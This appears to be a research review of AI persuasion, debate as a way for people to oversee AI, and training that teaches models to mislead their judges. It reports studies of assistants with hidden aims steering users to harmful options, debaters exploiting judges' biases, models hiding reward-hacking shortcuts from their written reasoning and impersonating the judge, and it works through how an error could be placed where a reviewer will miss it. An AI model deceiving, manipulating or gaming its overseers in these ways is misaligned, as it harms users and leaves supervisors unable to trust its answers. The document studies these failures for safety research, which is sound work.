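The program that selected replies is also a practical test of the search argument. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the AI wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models about a third more persuasive but barely helped commercial ones. The researchers suggest that the commercial models' candidates were too similar for choosing among them to make much difference. The earlier calculation with 500 explanations assumed that the candidates were independent, and searching helps less when they aren't. Still, the program could compare only replies written under the same prompt, so a wider search might achieve more.

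### Persuasion and accuracy

The number of factual claims explained the results better than personalization did. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions. The researchers inferred that AI might out-persuade even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information so quickly. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI did out-persuade them.

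More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. Overall, a fact-checking AI rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was prompted to use facts and evidence and 78% under other prompts. Selecting persuasive replies from open models lowered accuracy by about two points. The researchers estimated that an AI combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training methods would move people by 15.9 points, and that 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

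The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the cause of the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. An AI trained only to persuade could therefore fill its explanations with errors even though truthful claims would have worked as well, and a supervisor who can't check the claims could still believe the errors.

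### Hidden aims and psychological tactics

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) measured harmful choices instead of changes of opinion. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The 233 participants chose either between products, such as fitness trackers, or between ways of handling emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. One harmful tracker was cheap but required a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI assistant for at least ten turns.

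All the assistants ran on GPT-4o. One had instructions to act in the user's interest. A second had a hidden aim. Its prompt offered it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics, such as guilt trips, charm and false urgency.

| Assistant | Shifts to a harmful option, products | Shifts to a harmful option, emotional problems |
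|---|---|---|
| Acting in the user's interest | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the one with a hidden aim. With either set of figures, a hidden aim greatly increased harmful choices, and the list of tactics did not increase them further. The results for ratings were less consistent. The tactics had a larger effect on ratings for product choices and a smaller one for emotional problems.

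The tactics may also have made people suspicious. In the product scenarios, 28.9% of participants whose assistant had the list of tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still described their assistant as helpful. GPT-4o may already have been skilled enough at persuasion without the list, in which case adding it mostly made the model's behavior easier to notice.

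This experiment can't show how much tailoring contributed, because it had no assistant with a hidden aim but no personality scores for comparison. Every assistant, including the helpful one, received the participant's scores on a short personality test, and both manipulative assistants had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities associated with those traits. The scenarios were also hypothetical, so participants had no money at stake, and people may be more careful when buying something for themselves.

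### Who is easier to mislead

Tailoring would be most useful to a manipulator if people differed a lot in what they failed to notice. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) looked for such differences in *When AI Persuades*. Their 205 participants each saw 40 exam-style questions with an AI's answer and explanation, and rated how much they trusted it from 1 to 7. The AI was wrong on 30 of the questions. Its explanations varied in reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, but the researchers assigned these styles at random instead of fitting them to the person.

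Participants said the explanation was the main reason for about 65% of their ratings. In those cases, they trusted wrong answers almost as much as right ones (4.53 and 4.59). When they relied on their own knowledge, their trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. This shows that the explanations gave them little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. It doesn't prove that reading explanations made them worse judges, because people probably relied on the explanation when they knew nothing about the subject.

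Participants trusted wrong answers 1.3 points less than right ones when the questions were easy, but slightly more when they were hard. They also trusted wrong answers more than right ones in medicine and business, but not in mathematics, history or law. The most convincing false explanations resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics in a neutral tone. Flattery and displays of empathy were generally less convincing. Similarly, the list of tactics added little in the study by Sabour and colleagues.

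Some groups distinguished right from wrong answers better than others. People with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted wrong answers almost 0.6 points less than right ones, compared with 0.2 points for people with less education. The gap was 0.14 points for participants aged 18 to 24, which could be due to chance. It was 1.07 points for those over 64, though there were few of them. Averages for such broad groups would give an AI only a rough idea of which false explanation a particular person would accept.

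Fan and colleagues also describe people who already trusted AI strongly as especially vulnerable, but their data support this only in that these participants gave wrong answers higher trust scores than other groups did. The same participants were good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They trusted wrong answers 1.17 points less, a larger gap than in any other trust group. A supervisor like this might catch many errors when comparing two answers but still approve too many wrong answers when judging each one alone. All these comparisons are less certain than the paper's P values suggest, because the analysis mostly treats 40 ratings by one person as if they came from 40 people.

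### Arguing back

Conversational tailoring also depends on how much people reveal. In the experiments that Tomaino describes, people argued back less and changed their minds more when they believed they were talking to an AI. Better arguments can't explain the difference, because the AI had the same instructions to argue against participants' initial views whether or not they believed it was an AI.

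Salvi and colleagues saw a similar pattern. Participants who thought their opponent was an AI moved further towards its side, whether or not they were right. But they may have guessed that it was an AI because its arguments were good. Tomaino's experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decided what to tell participants about their partner. By contrast, Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports on a study in which belief changed by similar amounts whether people thought the AI was a machine or a person. This may be because people who believe a conspiracy theory have objections ready whoever they are talking to, while few people have thought much about whether to exercise in the morning, one of Tomaino's topics.

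Someone who doesn't argue with an AI resists it less, but she also gives it less information for tailoring its argument. If she objects to a particular step, she shows the AI which step needs a better defense. The consultants who challenged GPT-4's recommendations may have had this problem, since their challenges revealed what they doubted. A supervisor could protect herself by raising her doubts with a separate copy of the AI that has no stake in the answer, instead of with the copy whose work she is checking.

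### Fitting an explanation to what a person can't check

The experiments on personalization mostly fitted arguments to people's opinions, demographics or personality. To fit a false explanation to someone's cognitive limits, an AI would instead need information about which steps they can check, how long an argument they can follow and which mistakes they tend to miss. It would then have to put the falsehood where they won't find it.

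Placing an error where a particular reviewer is least likely to catch it could have a much larger effect than personalizing political arguments. Suppose an explanation has four steps, one of which must be false. A reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an error in three of the steps, but only a 10% chance in the fourth, which uses statistics she never learned. If the AI places the error at random, she catches it 70% of the time. If the AI identifies her weak step and puts the error there, she catches it 10% of the time. Even if it identifies the weak step only half the time and otherwise picks one of the others, she catches the error 50% of the time. Reviewers with different training would have different weak steps, so a model of the individual reviewer would help more than it does with political arguments, which move most people about equally.

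These numbers are invented, and the AI may not be free to choose where the error goes. The evidence that such tailoring would work is indirect. Fan and colleagues found that people were worse at spotting wrong answers when questions were hard and better when they used their own knowledge. But Danry and colleagues found that people who were good at resisting their first intuition were no harder to mislead, so it isn't obvious which limits an AI would need to know about. None of these experiments gave an AI a measure of what a person could check and then tested whether the AI used it to mislead them.

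A direct test could use questions with known answers, such as whether a short computer program works or whether a set of trial results supports a drug. Researchers would first test which kinds of step each participant could check and how many steps they could follow. An AI would then write explanations for right and wrong answers in three versions:

- one fitted to the participant's own test results
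- one fitted to another participant's results
- one fitted only to the participant's age, education and other demographic details.

All versions should have the same length, tone and number of claims, since the number of claims can itself affect persuasion. The most informative test would compare explanations fitted to the participant with explanations fitted to someone else. The AI would put the same effort into both, so any difference would come from having the right user model. If the right user model raised acceptance of wrong answers from 30% to 35%, researchers would need about 1,400 independent judgments of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is about nine times the number of debates Salvi and colleagues held with each version of GPT-4.

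The effect of tailoring on explanations for right answers also matters, because good teachers adapt to what people can follow. Suppose tailoring raised acceptance of right answers from 60% to 80% and of wrong answers from 30% to 60%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 20, and acceptance would be weaker evidence that an answer was right.

A second stage could withhold the test results from the AI and let it question participants, to see whether it could find the steps they were likely to miss. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) measures beliefs after each turn of a conversation, including beliefs about personal decisions such as whether to leave a stressful job. The same method could show whether participants began to accept a wrong answer just after revealing what they couldn't check. Researchers could then add an opposing AI with the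 same user model, which it could use to identify the step a participant was likely to miss, explain that step to her, and tell her to check it first.

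## Whether human judges find the truth in AI debates

Since 2022, several groups have asked people to judge debates about questions with known answers. Debate helped the judges in most of the later experiments, but one of the newest shows that a debater can also gain votes by presenting the same evidence differently.

### Debates about a hidden text

The first experiments used arguments written by people. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues asked writers who knew a story to argue for the right or the wrong answer to a question about it. Judges who had not read the whole story did no better with one argument for each answer than with no arguments.

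Real debates include replies, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of rebuttals. Sixteen judges had up to five minutes to search the story for each answer. They were right 74.8% of the time when they also saw excerpts picked by the arguments' writers, and 72.2% when they saw the arguments and rebuttals as well, a difference that could be due to chance. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, because the researchers rated a sample of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. A stronger incentive to abstain when unsure cut wrong answers to about 13%, with or without the arguments, but judges then left about a fifth of the questions unanswered.

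Debate began to help when researchers hid the story from the judge. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, as debaters and judges. Only the debaters could read the story. The judge saw their arguments and the short passages they quoted, which the software highlighted to show they were genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which one person argued for a randomly assigned answer. The debates also took fewer rounds and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average.

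Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the formula

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. The logarithm punishes confident mistakes. A judge who gave the right answer only a 10% chance would lose 3.3 points, while one who said 50% at the start and stopped would lose 1. Judges of debates scored −0.89 on average and judges of consultancies −1.24. By this measure, people who listened to a single adviser did worse than if they had refused to listen.

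The benefit of debate did not appear with GPT-4. Judges were right in 78% of debates between copies of GPT-4 and in 80% of consultancies. It often repeated quotations it had already used, and it defended wrong answers so badly that judges caught it more easily when it was lying. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with a newer version, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 drafts of each argument and kept the one it rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help.

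A debate can tell judges more when they can't read the text. Judges who could search the story were already right about three times in four, so the arguments told them little they couldn't find themselves. Judges who couldn't see the story depended on the debaters for almost everything, and debaters who left out a passage that hurt their case could expect the opponent to quote it. A consultant had no opponent to do this. According to Michael and colleagues, in 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

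The verified quotations probably matter as much as the hiding. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and the judge couldn't tell. Suppose two AIs argue about whether a drug damaged a patient's liver. If they can quote her medical record and software confirms the quotation, the judge might settle the question by reading one line. Otherwise, the judge has only their conflicting claims.

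The judges in these experiments lacked information that the debaters had, but anyone who read the story could have checked the answer. The experiments did not test the harder case of a supervisor who has every trial record but cannot follow the analysis. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may reason better than their supervisors as well as know more. They also say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models, since the models they tested had received training that encourages honesty.

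### Judges who already believe something

Fictional stories are also convenient because nobody holds opinions about them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the ideal judge as someone who begins neutral and doesn't know which side the untrusted AI favors. Few real supervisors will fit this description. Someone who has spent a year building a model will usually have a view on whether it is safe.

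In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half held skeptical ones. They assessed claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. GPT-4o argued in three rounds, citing sources the researchers had given it, and the judges could ask questions. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

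In the consultancy sessions, where each judge had a single adviser, judges who started out wrong ended up right 75% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth. Judges who started out right ended up wrong 51% of the time when the consultant argued for the falsehood. Consultants were more persuasive when they argued for the truth, but because more judges started out right than wrong, slightly more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

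Debate raised accuracy by about seven points both among people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and among skeptics. Its advantage over consultancy was clear only in the mainstream group, which was 15 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Among skeptics the advantage was about five points, which could be due to chance. Before the debates, people with mainstream views judged 64% of the claims correctly and skeptics 62%. General skepticism about COVID-19 therefore barely affected their initial answers, so the experiment was only a mild test of whether debate can overcome prejudice.

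Carro and colleagues made prior beliefs matter more in their October 2026 experiments, which had 507 participants. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about. For each one, participants first chose between a true and a false general statement, such as whether or not people have managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. They then answered a narrower question whose wrong answer fitted the false general statement. For supersonic aircraft, the question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or only paid for research into them and then lost interest.

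The participant next read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and answered the narrower question again. One debater pointed to Concorde, which flew passengers from 1976. The other argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Participants could not verify quotations, and each judged only one debate, so nobody could improve with practice.

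The researchers wanted roughly equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs, so when one group was too large, they discarded some of its responses at random. The accuracy before the debate therefore doesn't show how much the public knows. The counts of people who changed their answers are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| | Debate (92 judges) | Consultancy (80 judges) |
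|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The groups started ten points apart, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The people who read debates had more room to improve, and their accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50% even if they had all answered at random the second time. But random answering would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate. About a third of the judges who were wrong changed their minds, compared with about a tenth of those who were right, so debate does seem to have moved people towards the truth.

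It is less certain that debate beat consultancy, because with so few judges the nine-point gap in final accuracy could easily have arisen by chance. Consultancy made people much surer of their answers without making them more accurate, which is more worrying for anyone who relies on a single adviser.

Most judges who began with the false general belief still chose the wrong answer after the debate, though their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%. The rules may also have helped the honest debater. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue in line with one of the general statements, so the dishonest one had to defend a large falsehood, such as that nobody had built a working supersonic airliner. A dishonest debater who was free to choose would probably pick a smaller falsehood that was harder to refute.

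Another 89 participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, which is not reliably better than guessing. This result is only weak evidence for the researchers' suggestion that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

Across these four sets of experiments, judges' final accuracy was nine or ten percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, except when GPT-4 was the debater in 2023. This agreement is encouraging because the experiments used different questions, judges and models. But consultancy is a pessimistic baseline, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. If a real AI were right 95% of the time, people would do better by accepting its answers than by judging any of these debates. The comparison is most useful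 for supervisors who have no idea whether an AI is telling them the truth.

### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their answers afterwards rather than convening juries to vote. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and in 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, and the latter was the highest final accuracy of any method with human judges in the study.

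Most of that improvement came from reading the debate. The individual judges in these groups gained a net 13 points, while the groups gained 19. Weighting by confidence put only two more of the 72 groups on the right side, which is too few to show that weighting helps.

The members' initial beliefs made a much larger difference. After the debate, the majority was right in 83.3% of groups where most members had started with the true general belief, compared with 41.7% of groups where most had started with the false one. As in the jury calculation, voting does little to protect against an error that most jurors share.

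Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In a separate condition, groups of two to four people who had read a debate discussed it in an online chat for 3 to 10 minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it. When a person instead discussed the debate with two AIs, one arguing for each answer, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. A few minutes of online chat among strangers is a weak test of what a panel of specialists could do in a day. Still, the result gives developers no reason to pay for discussion instead of collecting independent votes.

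### Presentation that moves the verdict

In the experiments so far, debaters tried to win, but nobody instructed them to exploit particular weaknesses in human reasoning. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also from October 2026, describes an experiment in which the researchers did exactly that. They used four detective stories with known culprits. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and both drew on the same facts. For each story, the researchers made one plain debate and 16 others in which one side used one of four techniques:

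- anchoring, by building later arguments around the facts it had presented at the start
- fallacies, such as misstating the opponent's position or offering a false choice
- jargon that sounded legal or forensic
- length, with more words and supporting detail for the same overall argument.

The experiment used 68 debates. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for identifying the culprit. Pooled across the four techniques, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for single techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but each was based on about 75 judges and none was statistically significant alone. The experiment is good evidence that presentation can sway judges, but it doesn't show which technique developers should worry about most.

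Speaking order mattered more than any of this. Judges were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was larger in the plain debates, where the figures were 75% and 32%. Across both orders, judges were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two suspects. The researchers had deliberately made the task hard by choosing as the innocent suspect the one whom readers of the original story most often believed guilty.

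The order effect also makes the 8.6-point estimate harder to interpret. Judges sided with the first speaker in 71% of the plain debates, 67% of the debates where the first speaker used a technique, and 50% of those where the second speaker did. The estimate is about half the gap between 67% and 50%. Compared with the plain debates, however, the techniques didn't help the first speaker but raised the second speaker's share of judges by about 21 points. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so this pattern may be due to chance. It could also mean that the techniques mostly help a debater who would otherwise be losing.

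Most judges didn't notice the manipulation. When the researchers asked afterwards which side had seemed more biased, only 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate picked the side that used manipulation, and 11% also recognized the technique. About half of those who had read a debate without manipulation reported bias too. Judges who identified the manipulative side were less likely to have voted for it (48% compared with 63%), but they were no more accurate. This makes sense, because the researchers had given the techniques to the truthful side as often as to the other, so knowing which argument was slanted didn't tell a judge which conclusion was false.

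Experience didn't help people either. Judges who said they knew the technique well were just as likely to follow it as other judges, and people very familiar with detective stories did worse than those who weren't.

The figure of 8.6 points could be high or low for techniques like these. Before showing the debates to people, the researchers tested them on six AI judges. They kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one AI judge towards the manipulated side and none away from it, and they rewrote the rest. Unscreened techniques would presumably work less well. But the researchers did not tailor the arguments to individual judges, and no AI had practiced on people to learn what works. A debater with an accurate user model might do considerably better.

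### Average-case and worst-case reliability

Debate can improve people's judgment on average and still leave them vulnerable to a debater who exploits their biases. So the two 2026 studies don't necessarily contradict each other, even though debate corrected false beliefs in one and rewarded presentation in the other.

Suppose an honest debater wins 58% of the time when neither side uses tricks, which is close to the final accuracy that Carro and colleagues found. Suppose also that tricks shift the win rate by nine percentage points, as in the detective debates. If only the liar uses them, the honest side wins 49% of the time. If both sides use them and the effects cancel, it wins 58% again. This is only an illustration, because the numbers come from different questions and different judges, but it shows that a fairly weak technique could erase the honest side's advantage, on which the 2018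 case for debate depends.

In the detective experiment, judges were right about half the time whether or not the debaters used tricks, because each side used them equally often. The experiment therefore doesn't show that tricks help liars more than honest debaters. But an honest AI may have fewer tricks available, because it can't use a fallacy without giving up some of its honesty. It can still write at length or keep returning to its opening facts.

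What a supervisor should conclude depends on whether she needs average-case or worst-case reliability. Let s be one way of arguing for a false answer, and A(s) the share of judges who reach the right verdict when a debater argues that way. Then

average-case reliability = the mean of A(s) over the ways debaters usually argue

worst-case reliability = the lowest A(s) among the ways a debater could argue.

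Suppose a liar has ten ways to defend a false answer. Judges see through nine of them 90% of the time and through the tenth only 20% of the time. If an experiment picks among the ten at random, judges will be right 83% of the time on average. Adding participants would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't reveal the weakness to the tenth way. A debater that finds the tenth way can use it in every debate, and judges will then be right only 20% of the time. Training debaters on the judges' verdicts would encourage them to do this.

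None of the experiments with human judges measured the worst case. Carro and colleagues say their results concern the average case, because their debaters argued for fixed statements instead of looking for the claims most likely to fool a judge. Michael and colleagues warn that their student debaters may have missed powerful dishonest strategies or given up on them too soon. The detective experiment went further and tried four techniques chosen to exploit known biases, but a trained AI could look for weaknesses that psychologists haven't identified. Researchers can't try every argument, so they can't measure the worst case directly and can only search harder for misleading arguments and see how far judges' accuracy falls.

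For some uses, judges' average accuracy may be enough. A hospital might use debates to help staff with many small, easily reversed decisions, using models that nobody has trained to win. If the debates improve most decisions, an occasional bad one may be tolerable. Average accuracy is less reassuring when a developer trains an AI on the judges' verdicts or suspects that a model is trying to get through a safety review, because the AI is then pushed towards whatever argument the judge handles worst.

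### Aids for judges

Researchers have suggested many ways to make judges more reliable. They have tested only some of them on people judging debates.

| Aid | Tested with human judges? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the debaters questions | Yes | No change in accuracy |
| Setting aside verdicts given with low confidence | Yes | Higher accuracy when neither side had instructions to exploit biases |
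| A vote among three judges | Yes, with groups put together afterwards | Higher accuracy |
| Discussion among judges | Yes | No change in accuracy |
| Another round before a final verdict | No | |
| Directing judges to physical evidence | No | Judges who cited it were right more often |
| Checklists | No | |
| Juries chosen for diversity | No | |

Khan and colleagues found that judges were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or only read the finished debate. This is surprising, because questions let judges steer a debate towards whatever they are unsure of. The debaters may have limited the judges' accuracy. When judges got an answer wrong, the most common reason was that the honest side had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

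Keeping only the verdicts of confident judges gives mixed results. When Khan and colleagues set aside verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the same cutoff raised accuracy from 61% to 74%. In the detective debates, however, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the manipulator. Those questions were harder, which may explain part of the difference. But developers should be wary of this filter, because it has worked only when neither debater was told to exploit the judge's biases.

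A quarter of the wrong verdicts in the debates run by Michael and colleagues came from judges who stopped after a single round, and another 8% came from judges who stopped as soon as they had changed their minds. In both cases, the opponent had no chance to answer the argument that had just convinced the judge. The scoring rule may have encouraged judges to stop early, because it deducted points for each extra round. The researchers suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both situations, and this would be easy to require.

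Speaking order is also fairly easy to deal with, because half of the judges can read the debate in each order. This would stop a debater from gaining by going first, but it would not make the judges more accurate. In the plain detective debates, it would combine a group that was right 75% of the time with one that was right 32% of the time.

The suggestion about physical evidence comes from judges' written explanations of their verdicts. Those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. But the pattern comes mostly from one story about a stolen necklace, in which the thief's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet. Judges who cited physical evidence there were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. Many of the others suspected a colonel with large pockets. In a story about a missing football player, judges who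 cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others. Relying on physical evidence also didn't protect judges against the techniques. If judges were told to look for it, a dishonest debater could emphasize whatever physical evidence supported its side.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* borrows the idea of a checklist for judges from research on courtroom judges and from the scoring guides used in debating competitions. Before deciding, a judge would assess how well the evidence supports each side, whether the reasoning is valid, and whether each side has answered the other's objections. This might slow people down and make a missing answer more obvious. It would help less if the judge can't recognize a fallacy, because she would mark the faulty reasoning as valid, and completing the checklist could even make her more confident in a wrong verdict.

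The case for diverse juries is based mostly on theory and on AI judges, whose discussions improved accuracy only in panels that combined different models and personas. Diversity might matter for human juries too, because the groups that Carro and colleagues put together did much worse when most members began with a false belief. But a developer wouldn't know which potential jurors held the true belief on a new question, so mixing people with different views would break up some correct majorities as well as wrong ones. It would help most when the developer would otherwise have recruited people who all share the same mistake, such as employees who want their own model to be safe.

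An aid that helps judges against today's debaters could also fail once debaters adapt to it. A better test would let debaters practice against judges who use a checklist, or against a mixed jury, and then measure whether those judges still find the truth more often than judges without help.

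## Whether training teaches models to mislead their judges

In most experiments so far, AIs argued for false claims because researchers told them to. The theoretical worry is that training will teach an AI to mislead people without anyone asking it to. To test this, researchers have to train a model to win approval and compare it with the same model before training. They have tried this with human evaluators, simulated users and, more recently, AI judges.

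### Training on approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after standard training on human feedback. People had between 3 and 10 minutes to judge each of the models' answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. They approved more answers after the training, but the models had not become better at either task. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 points on the programming problems.

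The trained models defended wrong answers about a text with invented or selective evidence. They also wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the tests people thought to run. No one told the models to do any of this. We would expect it if selecting answers for approval also selects persuasive falsehoods. The time limit probably made the effect larger, though people who rate answers for a living also work quickly.

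Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the problem with a probe, a simple program that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Probes that worked on models deliberately built to mislead did not work on these models. One possible reason is that a model can learn what convinces people without representing its answer as false, in which case a probe would have no hidden knowledge to find.

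Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from users instead of paid evaluators. Another AI played the users, who wanted advice, emotional support or help with bookings. The models reliably learned to manipulate these simulated users. For example, when a booking system returned an error, a trained model might tell the user the booking had gone through.

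Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognize those users and behaved well with everyone else. This would be hard to notice, because an auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would see only about two with vulnerable users on average, and would have a 13% chance of seeing none. Extra safety training and filtering by an AI judge helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers designed some users to be vulnerable, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to target such people but doesn't show how common they are.

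Both studies used models much weaker than today's. In later experiments with DeepSeek v4 Pro, a 2026 model, its beliefs about oversight and the grader's abilities affected whether it gamed a task. Much of the newer research on training concerns either AI judges, which are cheap enough to score every answer, or the reasoning that models write before they answer.

### Pressure on written reasoning

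A model's written reasoning is useful to supervisors because it sometimes reveals a shortcut that the final answer hides. Researchers call such shortcuts reward hacking, because the model earns its reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results.

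Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to the results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

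Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and 126 at the end, to match the 26% increase. The number it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was cheating more and hiding about four times as many shortcuts.

The model could score better under the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. The second was probably easier to learn. In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was no longer visible, it mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty made the model stop mentioning hacking.

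The explanation became less faithful because training rewarded how it looked. Training would have made the incriminating sentences rarer whether or not the model intended to hide anything. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning. The run was small and didn't produce a model that Google released, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was found to be unusually good at this only after its release, once a test for it existed. A model with more control might learn to leave things out more easily.

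### Training AIs to debate

Debate is supposed to counter this kind of pressure. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported an early success, in which AI judges answered reading questions more accurately after the debaters had trained to win. Accuracy did not improve when the researchers trained consultants, who face no opponent, to persuade the judge. But the researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment did not show whether debate would teach an AI to give better answers of its own.

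*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, tested this in August 2026. One model played two roles, Alice and Bob, and learned from both. Alice solved a competition mathematics problem, and Bob criticized her solution within a word limit that ranged from 50 to 150 across runs. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favor, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

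For comparison, they trained Alice with the same judge but without Bob. Her reward kept rising, but her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to use authoritative language, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. These impersonations appeared in about 90% of her solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and often just repeated her steps.

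Kenton and colleagues measured how much the judge's verdicts still revealed about correctness with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

where TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the same for wrong answers. A value of 1 means that every verdict is right, and 0 means that verdicts say nothing about correctness. Suppose Alice gives 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. If the judge accepts 54 of the correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.71. If Alice becomes more persuasive and the judge accepts 58 and 32, it falls to 0.27. Her approval has risen from 62% to 90%, although her answers are no better.

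With Bob taking part, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point improvement is small and comes from only four debate runs and three runs without debate. Accuracy also stayed near its peak when there was a critic, which is more useful because a developer without an answer key would not know when accuracy had peaked and might easily train for too long.

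Bob, the critic, also had to learn, because in preliminary experiments a fixed critic was no better than none. Arcadia Alignment saw no clear benefit from improving the critic, but it selected the best drafts instead of training a model. Selection can only find arguments that the model already produces fairly often, while training can gradually teach it new ones.

### How the critic learned to exploit the judge

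Debate gave models a new way to hack the judge. Before the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques, he wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every debate, because the judge favored long arguments. The researchers conclude that debate training will probably teach current models to hack the judge unless developers restrict the players. Word limits solved this problem in their experiments, but also left Bob less room to explain a subtle mistake.

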